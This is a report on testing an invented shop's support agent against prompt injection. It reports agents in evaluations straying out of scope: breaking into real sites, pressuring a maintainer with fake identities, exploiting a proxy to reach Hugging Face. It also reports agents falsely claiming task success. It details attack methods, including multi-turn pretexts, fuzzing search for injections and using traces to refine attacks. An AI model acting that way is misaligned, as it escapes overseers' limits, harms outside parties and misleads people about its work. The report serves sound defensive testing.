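The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer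 refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute acknowledges that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

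Detection was the slowest part, taking about three days. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. The stop procedure then worked, with staff ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, meant to run its exercise without internet access. The models were told in their instructions that they had none, but a configuration error left the machines connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name for the target without noticing that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulation, and most runs stayed there. In a handful of runs, models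 broke into the real site instead and took actions such as extracting credentials and reaching a production database.

Reading the logs had not revealed this, partly because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of hacking anyway. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular now recommends checking names again before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. The company's account is hard to verify, however. A critic quoted by The Record objected that it gives no dates, doesn't name who is responsible for the corrective work and offers no criteria outsiders could use to check it.

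A correctly configured barrier can also fail. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) contrasts configuration errors of this kind with an evaluation at OpenAI in which the models had no direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that supplied software packages, moved to a machine with internet access, and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Gateway software has flaws too, so a gateway should have as few functions as possible and its own monitoring.

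### Lessons for a red team that uses AI attackers

Unlike the models in these exercises, the shop's support agent isn't instructed to hack anything. But a red team may use a second AI agent to write hostile tickets, watch the results and try again. That second agent is much like the models that UK AISI and Irregular were testing, with a goal, offensive instructions and many steps in which it could stray from its task.

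The network should therefore enforce the attacker's limits. Before each batch of runs, someone should try to reach an outside address from the attacker's machine and confirm that the attempt fails. This check would have exposed Irregular's error. The prompt should still state the scope and what the attacker may do with each kind of access. A live monitor should look for connections outside the test network, which are easier to recognise than suspicious behaviour in a log full of attacks.

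US agencies gave similar advice that October in ten voluntary practices for people who train and evaluate powerful agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses, logs that agents cannot tamper with, and decoys ("canaries") that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Operators should also confirm that these controls work before restarting after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also quotes the practices as saying that testers should use AI systems as red-teamers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

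The practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent, and they count an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed. So an attacker agent straying onto the internet would be a control incident, but a support agent obeying a hostile ticket would not. The shop needs its own plan for when the support agent obeys such a ticket.

The rate of ten runs in 122 from these incidents is for particular models on a hard task with filters off, so it can't be used to estimate how often another team's attacker would stray. Other teams still need good records. SC Media's columnist suggests asking whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell which runs it affected. A record of each run's configuration, including the model version, prompts, tool versions and network rules, would let the evaluator do so.

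### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's defined outcome occurred. For the shop's first hypothesis, the testers search their outside mailbox for the marker string from another customer's record and disregard the agent's own description of what it did.

Agents' descriptions of their own actions are unreliable even on ordinary tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the software. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, 75.8% of failures by agents that explicitly signalled completion were false claims of success. An agent under attack could likewise report sending an email when the mail tool had rejected the address.

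The opposite mistake, recording a successful attack as a failed one, is more dangerous. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with two toolkits, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, carry out a harmful action and then refuse the request. They suspect this happens because the toolkits tend to issue several tool calls in a batch, which leaves the model little chance to consider each one. A tester who read only the final reply would record these cases as successful defences.

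Their platform uses rules to judge outcomes. Each attack task has a script that creates the starting data and a hand-designed check that inspects the simulated services afterwards, for example to see whether the target data reached the attacker's account or an unverified payment went through. Feng and colleagues also judge each run with code, which can examine the recorded tool calls as well as the final state. They do not count an action as a violation if the agent only attempts or announces it.

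Checking only the final state can miss some outcomes. If a ticket makes the shop's agent read another customer's order and the agent then stops, the database is unchanged and only the trace contains the lookup. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found the same problem in ordinary work, where agents completed tasks by breaking rules along the way. GPT-5's success rate on the paper's retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when success required acceptable procedure as well as the right result. The shop's testers might therefore record separately whether the agent requested a forbidden lookup, whether the lookup returned the record, and whether the record reached the outside mailbox.

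Rules can be wrong too. A search for a marker string misses a leak if the agent summarises the order in its own words or encodes it. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test set for agents, had people check a sample of automated verdicts against the agents' behaviour. At the shop, someone should read every trace in which the agent looked up the wrong customer but the rule reported no leak.

### Where language-model judges err

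Some outcomes are hard to judge with a fixed rule, such as whether an email from the shop's address would deceive a customer. Testers often have another language model judge those traces. The quality of its verdict depends on the evidence they give it and the question they ask.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that the judges substantially overstated attackers' success. The error was worst for attacks that try many variants and keep the best, because the judge may wrongly pass one of the variants. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, 20 failures will produce at least one false success about 64% of the time.

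Judges that see evidence of what an agent did may perform better. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, a judge with such evidence agreed with people on 96 of 100 traces. In the other four, it reported a success that the people rejected. A significance test found no systematic bias, but four disagreements were too few for the test to reach the usual threshold, even with all four in the same direction. In a separate check of 150 verdicts, *Beyond Task Completion* found its own judge right 89.3% of the time.

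Even a few false positives matter when real successes are rare. Suppose 3 of the shop's 40 attempts succeed and the judge wrongly counts 5% of the other 37 as successes. That adds about two false successes to the three real ones, so the reported success rate is about 12% instead of 7.5%.

NIST found that a model reviewing transcripts spotted unintended shortcuts more reliably when it had the intended solution. For the shop, that would mean giving the judge the forbidden outcome, the invented records and the tool results. The judge also reads text that the attacker wrote, so a ticket that can redirect the agent might also redirect the judge. People should check every success the judge reports and a random sample of the failures.

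### From a count to a rate

The team should decide beforehand what counts as one attempt and how many it will make. An attempt might be one ticket followed by one run of the agent from a restored snapshot. If testers stop as soon as they have a success worth reporting, the success rate will look too high.

If 3 of 40 attempts send an invented customer's record to the outside mailbox, the observed rate is 7.5%, but another 40 attempts could easily give one success or six. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1.6% to 20.4%. Three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

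An attacker can send more than one ticket. If each ticket succeeds independently with probability p, all n tickets fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.075 and 20 tickets, that gives 1 − 0.925^20, or about 79%. The two ends of the interval for p give about 27% and 99%.

By the usual one-sided 95% standard, 0 successes in 40 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7.2%. This is the rate p at which 40 straight failures would have a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.05. An attack with that success rate would have about a 78% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries.

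| Result | Observed rate | 95% limits on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 40 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 79% (27% to 99%) |
| 0 in 40 | 0% | Up to 7.2% | Up to 78% |
| 0 in 299 | 0% | Up to 1.0% | Up to 18% |

As the last row shows, it takes 299 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and even then an attacker who tries 20 times could have almost a one in five chance of succeeding at least once. Money can be better spent on a control in ordinary code, such as a mail tool that rejects unregistered addresses, than on several hundred more tickets.

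A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent is incompetent. In Chen and colleagues' tests in customer-relationship software, indirect attacks succeeded only 9.3% of the time against an agent running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 53.8% against one running GPT-5.4 in the same toolkit. But the GPT-OSS-120B agent completed only 4.2% of the ordinary tasks there. Testers should run harmless tickets alongside the hostile ones to check whether the agent works at all.

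How testers choose attacks also affects what the success rate means. Chen and colleagues report overall success rates for indirect attacks between 17.7% and 55.7%, depending on the agent. They had refined each attack over up to ten rounds and kept those that beat a stand-in agent, so the rates measure how often attacks that worked on the stand-in also work on other agents. The rates would probably be lower for untried attacks and higher for attacks refined against the actual target.

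### When attempts are not independent

The 79% figure for 20 tries assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. Suppose instead that the shop's 40 attempts were eight different tickets sent five times each, and that all three successes came from one ticket. The overall success rate is still 7.5%, but the observed rate is 60% for that ticket and zero for the other seven. If those rates are accurate, an attacker who sends the working ticket 20 times is almost certain to succeed, while one who picks one of the eight at random and sends it 20 times has about a one-in-eight chance, so the 79% figure is wrong for both.

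The interval is misleading here too, because 40 attempts with eight tickets provide less information about tickets in general than 40 attempts with a different ticket each time. If one of the eight tickets works, the 95% exact interval for the share of similar tickets that work is about 0.3% to 53%. The testers should publish the count for each ticket, and try more tickets before repeating the old ones again. Repeats add almost nothing if the model's settings make its output nearly identical each time.

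Conditions can also change during a test. A model supplier may update the model halfway through, or the shop's fraud system may block an account after several suspicious tickets. Attackers also learn from failures, so their chance of success can be much higher on later tries than on the first.

At UK AISI, traces of earlier runs affected later ones. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that its model picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, and an interval calculated as if they were would be too narrow.

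New accounts and a restored snapshot prevent this in the shop's test copy. In a real attack, nothing is reset between attempts, and tickets that fail alone might work once several have accumulated. The team can test for that separately by running a series of attempts without removing the old tickets and counting each series as one attempt.

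## Black-box testing: the outside attacker's view

Black-box testers start with what any outsider could get. At the invented shop, that means the customer and stranger accounts in the test copy, the public website and a web page of their own. They know which outcomes the shop fears, but not the agent's tools or its database credential. Someone else on the team should keep the traces from the test copy, because an outsider wouldn't see them.

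| Step | What the testers do at the invented shop | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the agent behaves | Ask ordinary questions and send links to a page they own | Each suspected tool or limit, with the reply or server log that points to it |
| Attack as the user | Ask for another customer's orders, first plainly and then under a pretext | Account, exact message, reply, and any effect outside the conversation |
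| Plant content | Put instructions in each ticket field, web page and delivery note | The field, any sign that the text reached the agent, the outcome, and what the victim saw |
| Use several steps or a delay | Spread a request over many messages, or leave a ticket for a later run | The whole sequence, the time of planting, and the request that set the attack off |
| Probe the web surface | Look for open documentation, missing logins and revealing error messages | Each request and response, and the access it gave |

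### Learning the agent's tools and limits

Testers are better off starting with ordinary requests, because hostile ones may get an account blocked. A tester who asks where a parcel is and gets a dispatch date learns that the agent can look up orders. If the message includes a link to a page on the tester's own server, a new entry in the server's log shows that the agent also fetches web pages, so it could leak data in the addresses it requests.

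They can also ask the agent what tools it has. A language model may invent a tool or omit one, so each tool it lists is unconfirmed until the testers see its effect. Limits are harder to learn because, if the agent declines a $250 refund, an outsider can't tell whether the model followed its system prompt or the refund service rejected the call.

Many published tests skip this work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse a large public competition whose entrants could see the conversation they were attacking and the exact action they had to cause. They point out that real attackers would have to discover tool names and similar details themselves. Some practitioners automate the questioning. Praetorian, a security company, gave a second language model a script for talking to a client's agent because typing prompts one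 at a time was too slow.

### Attacks through the user's own messages

The testers first try a direct request at the shop, using one of their two customer accounts to ask for the other's orders and giving the correct customer number. If the agent answers, the shop has an ordinary access-control flaw, which anyone can exploit by trying customer numbers in sequence. If it refuses, the testers try pretexts, such as posing as staff or burying the request in a longer, legitimate task.

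Operators often rely on a filter that checks whether a message is on topic, but a harmful request can be on topic too, such as asking a shop's agent for somebody else's order. In a red-team exercise by the consulting firm Milliman, testers got past such a filter in nearly every category of an OWASP risk list.

Testers need more than a strange reply to report a finding. In *AI Security*, a page on how it tests agents, the security consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs) says its testers pursue an injection until it causes a real action or disclosure.

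Good results against injections typed directly into the chat are weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks through other channels. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported low failure rates for direct chat injections but higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

### Content that outsiders can plant

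Next, the testers separately test each place where an outsider can write. They start with a harmless instruction, such as a request to use an unusual word in the reply. If the word appears, the model received the text and acted on it. If it doesn't, they can't yet tell whether the agent read the text.

An attacker can plant text aimed at a particular future question. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, slides for the Black Hat security conference, Lynch (2025) gives the example of an email that Microsoft's Copilot retrieves when an employee asks about payroll. Copilot then asks the employee to log in again, and a link passes the password to the attacker. Lynch concludes more generally that anyone who can add text to the store an assistant searches can potentially control its output.

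Testers should also save what the user sees. For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent's final reply hid the attack, reasoning that users seldom read the record of tool calls. An attack the agent reveals to the user may still do damage, but someone is more likely to report it.

At the invented shop, the testers file 40 hostile tickets as the stranger. The environment returns to its saved snapshot before each ticket, and the agent then works through the queue. In three runs, an email containing the other customer's order reaches the testers' outside mailbox. Nothing arrives in the other 37, so the observed success rate is 7.5%, with the wide interval calculated earlier.

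The three emails prove that a stranger can obtain a customer's order, but not that he could obtain everyone's. The testers can make that more plausible by repeating the attack on a second invented customer. The 37 failures look the same from outside, so the testers can't tell whether the agent didn't read the ticket, the model ignored it, the lookup failed, or the mail tool refused the address.

### Attacks in several steps or after a delay

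An agent that refuses a request may grant it a few messages later. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Clawith, a workplace platform with several agents. An ordinary employee could talk to one agent, Morty, in a group chat. The employee couldn't contact a second agent, Meeseeks, which held a confidential memo about an acquisition, but Morty could.

The attacker in this case was Promptfoo's automated tool, posting from the employee's account. It first asked for the memo's figures, and Morty refused because the memo was for management only. A test that stopped there would have recorded a successful defence. After two more refusals, the tool claimed that the project lead had approved the request, and it supplied a supposed quotation. Morty accepted this without checking. The fifth message told Morty to contact Meeseeks directly, and Morty did so without mentioning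 who wanted the figures or that access had been disputed. Meeseeks returned all three figures, and Morty posted them in the group chat.

Promptfoo reported a similar pattern when it tested GPT-5.2 on its own, rather than as part of a company's agents. According to VentureBeat, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations. Promptfoo sells testing software, so it has an interest in reporting high success rates, but its results show the same trend as the Clawith case.

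Testers have to wait to see whether a delayed attack works. SRLabs checks whether anything written in one session can influence a later one, including entries that have no effect until something triggers them. A tester at the shop can file a ticket that mentions refunds, leave it in the ticket system for three days, and then have a customer ask for a refund. Unlike the 40 separate attempts, this test requires leaving old tickets in place.

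### Ordinary flaws around the agent

An outsider who wants the shop's orders may not need to attack the model, because the agent also has a website, a login system, a database and error pages. Any of these could have the same flaws as other software.

On 9 March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which describes how its autonomous agent attacked Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent began with no credentials or inside knowledge. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which programs send requests to an application. Twenty-two of these endpoints required no login.

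One of the 22 stored users' searches in a database. Its code correctly kept the search terms separate from the database command, but it pasted the field name sent with each term directly into the command. This allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker changes what a database command does by writing part of it. The database's error messages repeated the field names. In fifteen attempts, the agent used these messages to work out how the command was built and retrieved real records.

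CodeWall says its agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours, and that the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. It also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker with write access could have changed the instructions for every user at once, which is more than most prompt injections could achieve.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), issued two days later, confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. Kiledjian (2026) finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence, which seems fair. CodeWall may have counted records without opening those about clients, but neither account settles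 this. Some retellings claim more than CodeWall did. Milliman writes that the attack took the credentials of 57,000 users, while CodeWall listed only accounts.

McKinsey hadn't hired CodeWall. According to The Stack, the start-up's founder had asked a model to find prominent organisations with public policies on reporting security flaws, and the model suggested McKinsey.

SRLabs found an even simpler way into another company's assistant. The assistant ran on Django, a web framework, and somebody had left the live service in debug mode, which shows developers detailed information about errors. From there the testers reached administrative credentials and then the identity tokens the assistant held, without attacking the model. Rehme, Piontek and Marx argue in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* that the most severe flaws in AI assistants often have nothing to do with the AI.

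These cases show that a black-box test limited to prompts can miss the easiest way in. They come from companies that sell security tests, and two cases can't establish how common such flaws are. SRLabs calls its own example "one case, not a population". It checks exposed services and credentials before it tests the model, which would move the last row of the shop's table to the top. That order makes sense when time is short, since a tester can confirm a missing login in minutes and an attacker can exploit it on every try.

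### Automated search with only success or failure as feedback

Writing hostile tickets by hand is slow. Software testers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for failures. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to indirect prompt injection. Its attacker can change outside content, such as a product review, and learns only whether the attack worked.

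A black-box attacker has little information to work with. If each ticket at the shop has a 7.5% chance of working, the first success takes about 13 tries on average. The attacker can't tell whether any of the failures came close, so changing tickets at random would mostly be guessing.

AgentVigil gets more out of the same signal by trying each prompt on many tasks, where a task pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. A prompt that works on 3 tasks out of 30 is then better than one that works on none, even though each task returns only a yes or a no. The search has five steps:

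1. Collect attack templates from earlier research and online sources. These are the seeds.
2. Try each seed on a set of tasks and score it by the share on which it works, with a bonus for any task that no earlier prompt had broken.
3. Select a promising seed.
4. Have a helper model shorten it, expand it, rephrase it, combine it with another seed, or write a new one in a similar style.
5. Test and score the result, add it to the collection, and return to the third step.

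The bonus in the second step keeps the search from filling up with prompts that all break the same easy tasks. The third step has to balance seeds that have done well against seeds the search has rarely tried. AgentVigil arranges the seeds in a family tree and selects among them with a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 adds √(2 ln N / n) to a seed's average score, where N is the number of selections so far and n is the number of times the search has selected that seed.

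Suppose the search has made 50 selections. A seed with an average score of 0.4 over 20 selections gets a bonus of 0.63, for a total of about 1.03. Another seed with an average of 0.3 over two selections gets a bonus of 1.98, for a total of about 2.28, so the search tries that one next. Its bonus shrinks each time it is selected, so if its scores stay low, the search returns to the first seed. AgentVigil also counts each selection for the seed's ancestors in the tree, which lowers the bonus for a whole family the search has already explored.

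Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent with tools encounters planted instructions. AgentDojo's hand-written attacks worked on 38% of tasks against an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentVigil's starting prompts worked on 63%, and ten rounds of search raised that to 71%. On VWA-adv, a similar set for web-browsing agents, the respective figures against GPT-4o were 36%, 54% and 70%, although the five best prompts alone worked on 60%.

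Good seeds accounted for most of the gain on AgentDojo, while search accounted for about half of the gain on VWA-adv. When the researchers replaced their seeds with AgentDojo's own attacks, progress stopped after about four rounds. A small team that can't run a long search may get much of the benefit from a good collection of known attacks.

The prompts that AgentVigil had refined against o3-mini worked on only 3% of the same tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the plain hand-written attacks had worked on 12%. Defences also lowered the success rate against o3-mini. A detector for injected text cut it from 71% to 25%, and repeating the user's instruction after each tool call cut it to 12%. All these models are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the rates.

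In a demonstration similar to the invented shop example, the researchers ran a local copy of an online store and posted a hostile product review from an ordinary customer's account. Another user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mentioned fingerprint resistance. When the agent read the hostile review, it instead went to a web address the attacker had chosen.

The shop's testers have one agent and a few feared outcomes, so their search would have fewer tasks to score. They can add easier goals that an outsider can observe, such as making the agent fetch the testers' page or email a tester about his own order. A ticket that achieves one of these goals is a better starting point than one that achieves none.

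### Whether a trace is still black-box

An attacker learns much more from a failed attempt if it can see what the agent did. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to attack agents that run on another. The attacking model receives the agent's list of tools and a test that the agent has refused, and gets three tries to rewrite the test so that it works. The researchers varied how much the attacking model, DeepSeek-R1, saw of its earlier tries.

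| What the attacking model saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tries | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its earlier tests, and the fact that they had failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| The earlier tests and the agent's traces | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

When the attacking model could read the agent's traces, the share of refused tests that eventually succeeded rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. It could see, for example, that the agent had opened a hostile email and recognised it as phishing, and then make the next email look more legitimate. If it had known only that the attack failed, it would have had to guess why. A language model judged the outcomes, so the differences are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

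Zhou and colleagues call SIRAJ black-box because it doesn't need the model's weights or internal workings. Under this report's definitions it is gray-box, because the attacker has the tool list and the traces. But the classification depends on the product. A coding assistant may show its user every command it runs, which lets an outsider with an account read much of the trace. The shop's customers see only replies and emails, so a tester who reads the agent's traces sees more than any customer does.

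An attacker can sometimes get round this by becoming a user. In AgentVigil, the attacker has an account with the target agent and can practise on it before planting anything for a victim. If the product shows traces to its users, attackers can also study the traces from their own sessions. The team should therefore check what the real interface displays before deciding what to withhold from its black-box testers.

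### How much the success rate depends on the attacker

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from UK AISI to write new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and holding back the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks.

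The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. CAISI suggests that attackers may therefore succeed without detailed knowledge of the target system. However, the testers were not really outsiders, since AgentDojo's code is public and they had improved it themselves.

In the same study, CAISI took five harmful tasks, ranging from an innocuous email to the theft and deletion of a user's files, and attempted each attack 25 times. Retrying raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate rose no further because some tasks rarely worked however often the testers tried, so the shop should report the theft of orders separately from easier outcomes such as a misleading reply.

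The later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool, involved far more people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 models, with at least one success against each model. Dziemian and colleagues published the detailed results in March 2026. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%.

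Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These look low partly because of the rule about concealment. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the rules in only about half of those. A model with a low rate per attempt can also be vulnerable in many scenarios. Entrants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and successes against every model accumulated fairly steadily as attempts continued.

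Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker or red team that doesn't know which model the shop uses could therefore develop attacks against a model that is hard to attack, then try the successful ones on the shop.

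They describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, because entrants knew more than real outsiders would. That reasoning accounts for the entrants' knowledge but not their skill. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark, of very strong attacks, in which attacks succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The scenarios differed, but the gap between 0.5% and 63% shows that a success rate means little without a description of the attackers and the number of attempts.

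Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces some results from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026). The chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. It was 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

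Anthropic's card compares the company's own models with its competitors', but it applies the same benchmark to all of them. Figures from different companies' cards aren't comparable. When VentureBeat surveyed the cards in the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. The invented shop couldn't work out its own attack success rate from any of these figures, because that rate also depends on the shop's tools, system prompt and software checks.

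### Testing the automated testers

Promptfoo and several other tools offer automated black-box attacks as a service. When a service finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attacks, or the attacks may have been weak or never reached it. The GreyZone benchmark tests these services. To build it, Zhou and colleagues installed ten existing open-source agent applications and wrote 46 scenarios for them. Each scenario specifies the starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal and the attacker's access. A separate program then checks the application's own records for the forbidden outcome, so the result doesn't depend on the service's report.

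Several scenarios resemble the invented shop. In one, built on the shop software Shopware, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review but can't read anyone's orders. A customer asks her agent to look at the reviews and summarise her recent orders, and the attack succeeds only if the agent emails out her real data. Another checks whether the merchant's agent has marked a payment as refunded during a task that didn't authorise refunds.

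GreyZone can connect to four services, but its developers have published only two runs, both with Promptfoo. One was the leak at Clawith. In the other, Promptfoo had ten messages to get a secret key from Letta Code, a coding agent. The agent refused to reveal the key but agreed to test it against a server. Promptfoo then used the resulting error as a reason to ask for the full request, which contained the key. The agent refused that too, and the key appeared in none of its ten replies.

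Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one success and one failure aren't enough to rank Promptfoo against the other services, but their rule for interpreting failures is still useful. A run without a verified violation means only that this service didn't achieve this goal under these conditions. A run that broke down before the attack reached the target should be recorded separately and not counted as a defence.

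### Why a clean result is weak evidence

If all 40 tickets at the invented shop had failed, the upper limit on the true success rate, by the earlier arithmetic, would be about 7.2%. That limit applies only to tickets like those 40, and a determined attacker would write different ones. CAISI's own attacks succeeded against a model 81% of the time, but it would have reported 11% if it had stopped at the existing attacks.

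The testers may also have looked in the wrong place. CodeWall says McKinsey's internal scanners had found no problems in more than two years of live use, and that a widely used OWASP scanner also missed the SQL injection. CodeWall is a competitor commenting on other people's tools, but the flaw was real.

An empty mailbox doesn't show what stopped the attacks either. A mail tool that rejects outside addresses will keep rejecting them, but a model that ignored the instructions in these 40 tickets might follow instructions in others.

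If no attack succeeds, the person who runs the test environment can learn more by sending the same tickets to a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, for example one with an older model and no rule about other customers' orders. If the tickets fail there too, they were probably too weak to test anything, or they never reached the model. If some succeed, the testers at least know that their attacks can reach the model and work, and they can spend their remaining time on new kinds of ticket for the real configuration.

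## Gray-box testing: attacks informed by prompts, tool definitions and logs

During black-box testing, the testers at the fictional shop couldn't explain why 37 of their 40 hostile tickets had failed. For gray-box testing, the person who stored the traces gives them to the testers, along with the system prompt, tool definitions, an architecture diagram and any filter settings, but not the source code.

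### What each kind of inside knowledge allows

The system prompt shows a tester the exact wording of the operator's rules, including any gaps. If it's unclear whether the shop's $200 limit applies to each refund or to each order, the tester can ask for two refunds of $150, which is probably easier than getting one of $300. If the rule about other customers' orders has an exception for requests approved by a supervisor, the tester knows to claim that approval. Promptfoo's tool at Clawith had several messages refused before it tried a pretext of that kind.

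Tool definitions show the form a harmful call must take. The shop's lookup tool takes a customer number, and its description doesn't limit that number to the customer who wrote the ticket. The tool's code might still enforce that limit, so the testers make one lookup in the test copy and find that the tool accepts any customer's number.

*ToolTweak* (2025) measures how much such knowledge helps in a different attack, where a supplier words its tool's name and description so that agents choose the tool over its competitors. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker had seen the other tools and some of the users' queries, and about 60% of the time when the attacker had seen neither.

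An architecture diagram shows where each component runs and what it can connect to. If the shop's page-fetching tool runs on a server inside the company network, it may be able to open internal pages that outsiders can't reach, such as a stock-control panel without a login. An attacker could submit a ticket telling the agent to open that panel, so the missing login is a risk even though the panel isn't on the internet.

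Defence settings show testers which inputs a filter doesn't scan. If it scans the body of a ticket but not the sender's name, testers will put their attack text in the name. They can also switch a filter off to learn how the model behaves without it, as long as they report those attempts separately.

### Ordinary runs as a guide to where attacks fit

Traces of harmless runs are useful before anyone reads the failed attacks. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that turns existing tests of agents' abilities into tests of prompt injection. The toolkit first records the agent at work. A language model then marks the actions the task required and the text that informed them, and divides each tool result by who wrote each part.

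When a customer asks the shop about a late parcel, the agent has to reply by email, using the ticket and the order record. A trace of that run would also show that the order record contained the customer's delivery note when it reached the model, so the threat model's fifth hypothesis is worth testing.

It matters who wrote a piece of text because some people may legitimately influence the agent. Under MetaPI's rule, an attack by someone whose text the task relies on counts as prompt injection only if it achieves something that person has no authority to claim or decide. For example, a customer has the authority to report that her parcel arrived broken. If she is lying, getting a refund is ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection. But she has no authority to state that a supervisor has approved the refund. Testers who ignore this distinction will count some lies as injections.

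MetaPI's attacks either redirect an action the agent would take anyway or add a new one. In its tests on simulated personal apps, redirection succeeded more often. The shop's testers might therefore try changing the recipient of the agent's normal reply before asking the agent to send a second email.

The toolkit can also give the attacking model a description of the agent's defences. On VitaBench, a set of customer-service tasks, attacks worked 45.9% of the time against an undefended agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two methods of detecting injected text lowered that only to 43.5%. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful call with the right arguments, even if the call fails.

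### Where each failed ticket stopped

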